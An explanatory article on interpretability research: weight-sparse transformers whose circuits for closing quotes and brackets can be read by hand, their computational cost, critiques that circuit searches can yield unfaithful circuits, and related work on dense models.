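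The network had to work out the result of applying one reordering of four objects after another. There are 24 such reorderings, but only nine of the embedding neurons that encode them stayed active. This matches the nine entries of the 3 by 3 matrices that can represent the reorderings. One neuron was positive for every even reordering and negative for every odd one.

Making the diagrams readable reduced accuracy somewhat, from 98.5% to 98.0% on MNIST. The error on the square-root formula rose about elevenfold but remained small. All the networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor in at most two hours, and mathematicians already understood the structure of most of the tasks. The diagrams confirmed that structure and added some details, such as the three modules, but the experiments give little evidence about tasks whose structure is unknown.

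### A language model with one weight in a thousand

The main attempt to make a language model understandable from its connections is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The team trained transformers, the design behind most current language models, on Python code. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called channels. Neurons combine the values in some channels and write the result to others. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

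After every training step, the program set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. The optimiser still updated the zeroed weights, so a missing connection returned whenever its update was larger than the smallest surviving weight. The network could therefore rewire at every step, with a growth rule close to RigL's. Training began with a dense network, and the number of nonzero weights usually fell to its target over the first half of training. In most parts of the model, the program also let only a quarter of the activations be nonzero.

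Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes that could do the task alone. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes a channel. A second mask, learned after training, switches nodes on and off, holding each node that is off at its average activity over the training text. The search balances the error on the task against the number of nodes, and stops at an error equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

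At any given error, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance. The search only guarantees that the circuits are sufficient for the tasks, but this result shows that they were also necessary.

### Reading a circuit through the tokens

The channels have no spatial layout, so Gao and colleagues worked out their meaning from the tokens that activate them. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit.

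In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One early neuron is positive for both kinds of mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, 32 of which are outside the circuit.

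A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The same number of brackets therefore gives a lower average in a longer context. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens averages 0.05, while a nested list with two in 100 tokens averages 0.02. The model should then mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did, even with all its nodes switched on. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. This is the strongest evidence that the interpretation of the circuit is right, because it predicted a failure that the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

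The bracket circuit also shows how quickly the work grows. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and components omitted from the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task.

### What the sparse models cost

Making a model sparser without changing its total number of possible weights made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights led to smaller circuits and better predictions. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

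Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic in units built for solid blocks of numbers. On the H100, a widely used chip, these units are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones that can work with scattered weights. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that it cannot close completely, because a chip for scattered weights needs extra space for the wiring that delivers each one separately.

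### Does the search find the model's circuit or build a new one?

Learning a mask is a form of training. Earlier work found that a suitable mask can make even a network with random weights do well on vision tasks. A small circuit that solves a task might therefore be a product of training the mask rather than something the model had already learned.

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this on models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and on the third only two of the sparse models did. In the simplest task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori then made a nonsense version in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit that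 was more than 95% accurate, with about 30 nodes instead of about 10 for the real task. This control, like shuffled labels for connection maps, tests whether the method finds structure that isn't there, and it shows that a small, accurate circuit need not reflect something the model had learned.

Some nodes also changed roles. One was negative for women's names in the isolated circuit but positive for men's names in the whole model, so a description of it based on the circuit diagram would have been wrong.

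The most telling test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun matched the gender of the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man's name with a woman's, so choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name worked just as well. The whole model did not rely on this shortcut, since it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. But many of the 77 searches that met the error target found circuits that failed completely on same-gender sentences. The searches differed only in their random starting masks and the order of the examples.

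Drori mostly set switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results therefore do not show that the three circuits in the OpenAI paper are wrong. The bracket circuit also correctly predicted a failure, which is good evidence for that circuit. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their ablation test does not fully check a circuit. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. A commenter on Drori's post suggested switching off random or deliberately awkward combinations of the other nodes, so that a circuit could not succeed by relying on one convenient combination.

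Later work avoids the search by explaining one weight at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the OpenAI coding model, a matched pair of sparse and dense story models, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. An ICML abstract on the same question describes an automated method that uses a language model to help explain each weight's role over all the training text, not just on one task. The 2026 paper reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have such explanations, unlike those in dense models. It also counts the zeros as trivially explained. In a model that keeps one weight in 1,000, zeros are 99.9% of the weights, so only the result for the nonzero weights shows that the wiring is readable.

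### From small sparse models to the dense models in use

The small circuits, the confirmed prediction about long lists and the explanations of single weights support the idea that sparse wiring can make models readable. The objection is that companies deploy dense models, and a small, readable model may do the same job in a different way. Gao does not expect sparse models to replace dense ones. He calls the need to train new models a downside, which his team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

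Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models work alike. Largely the same tokens are hard for both, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models with different random starts. This is weak evidence about mechanisms, since some tokens are hard to predict for any model trained on the same text. The shared failure on long lists is better evidence, though dense models could lose track of brackets for other reasons.

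Gao and colleagues tested the link more directly by training a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate the activity of each into that of the other at every layer. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it would have for a single mark. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect. In these two cases, they could use what they learned from the sparse model to steer the dense one, but this doesn't show that the dense model normally computes the answer through the same steps.

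The other difficulty is scaling the method to larger models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to Gao's announcement of the paper by asking how the method would extend to a model's goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues suggest building readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020, or using bridges to study only a narrow part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception or refusal. They accept that more capable models may do complex things in ways that no simple description can capture.

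Sparse training may also be less necessary than it seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the computations of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely using their neurons as using sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activity with only a few units active at a time. If the result holds widely, researchers could trace circuits in dense models without training a sparse copy.

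Methods for dense models can mislead as well. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a popular tool that replaces a model's neurons with more readable units. On a toy problem with a known solution, the tool rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of single-step ones. Its explanation matched the model's behaviour but did not show how the model reached its answers.
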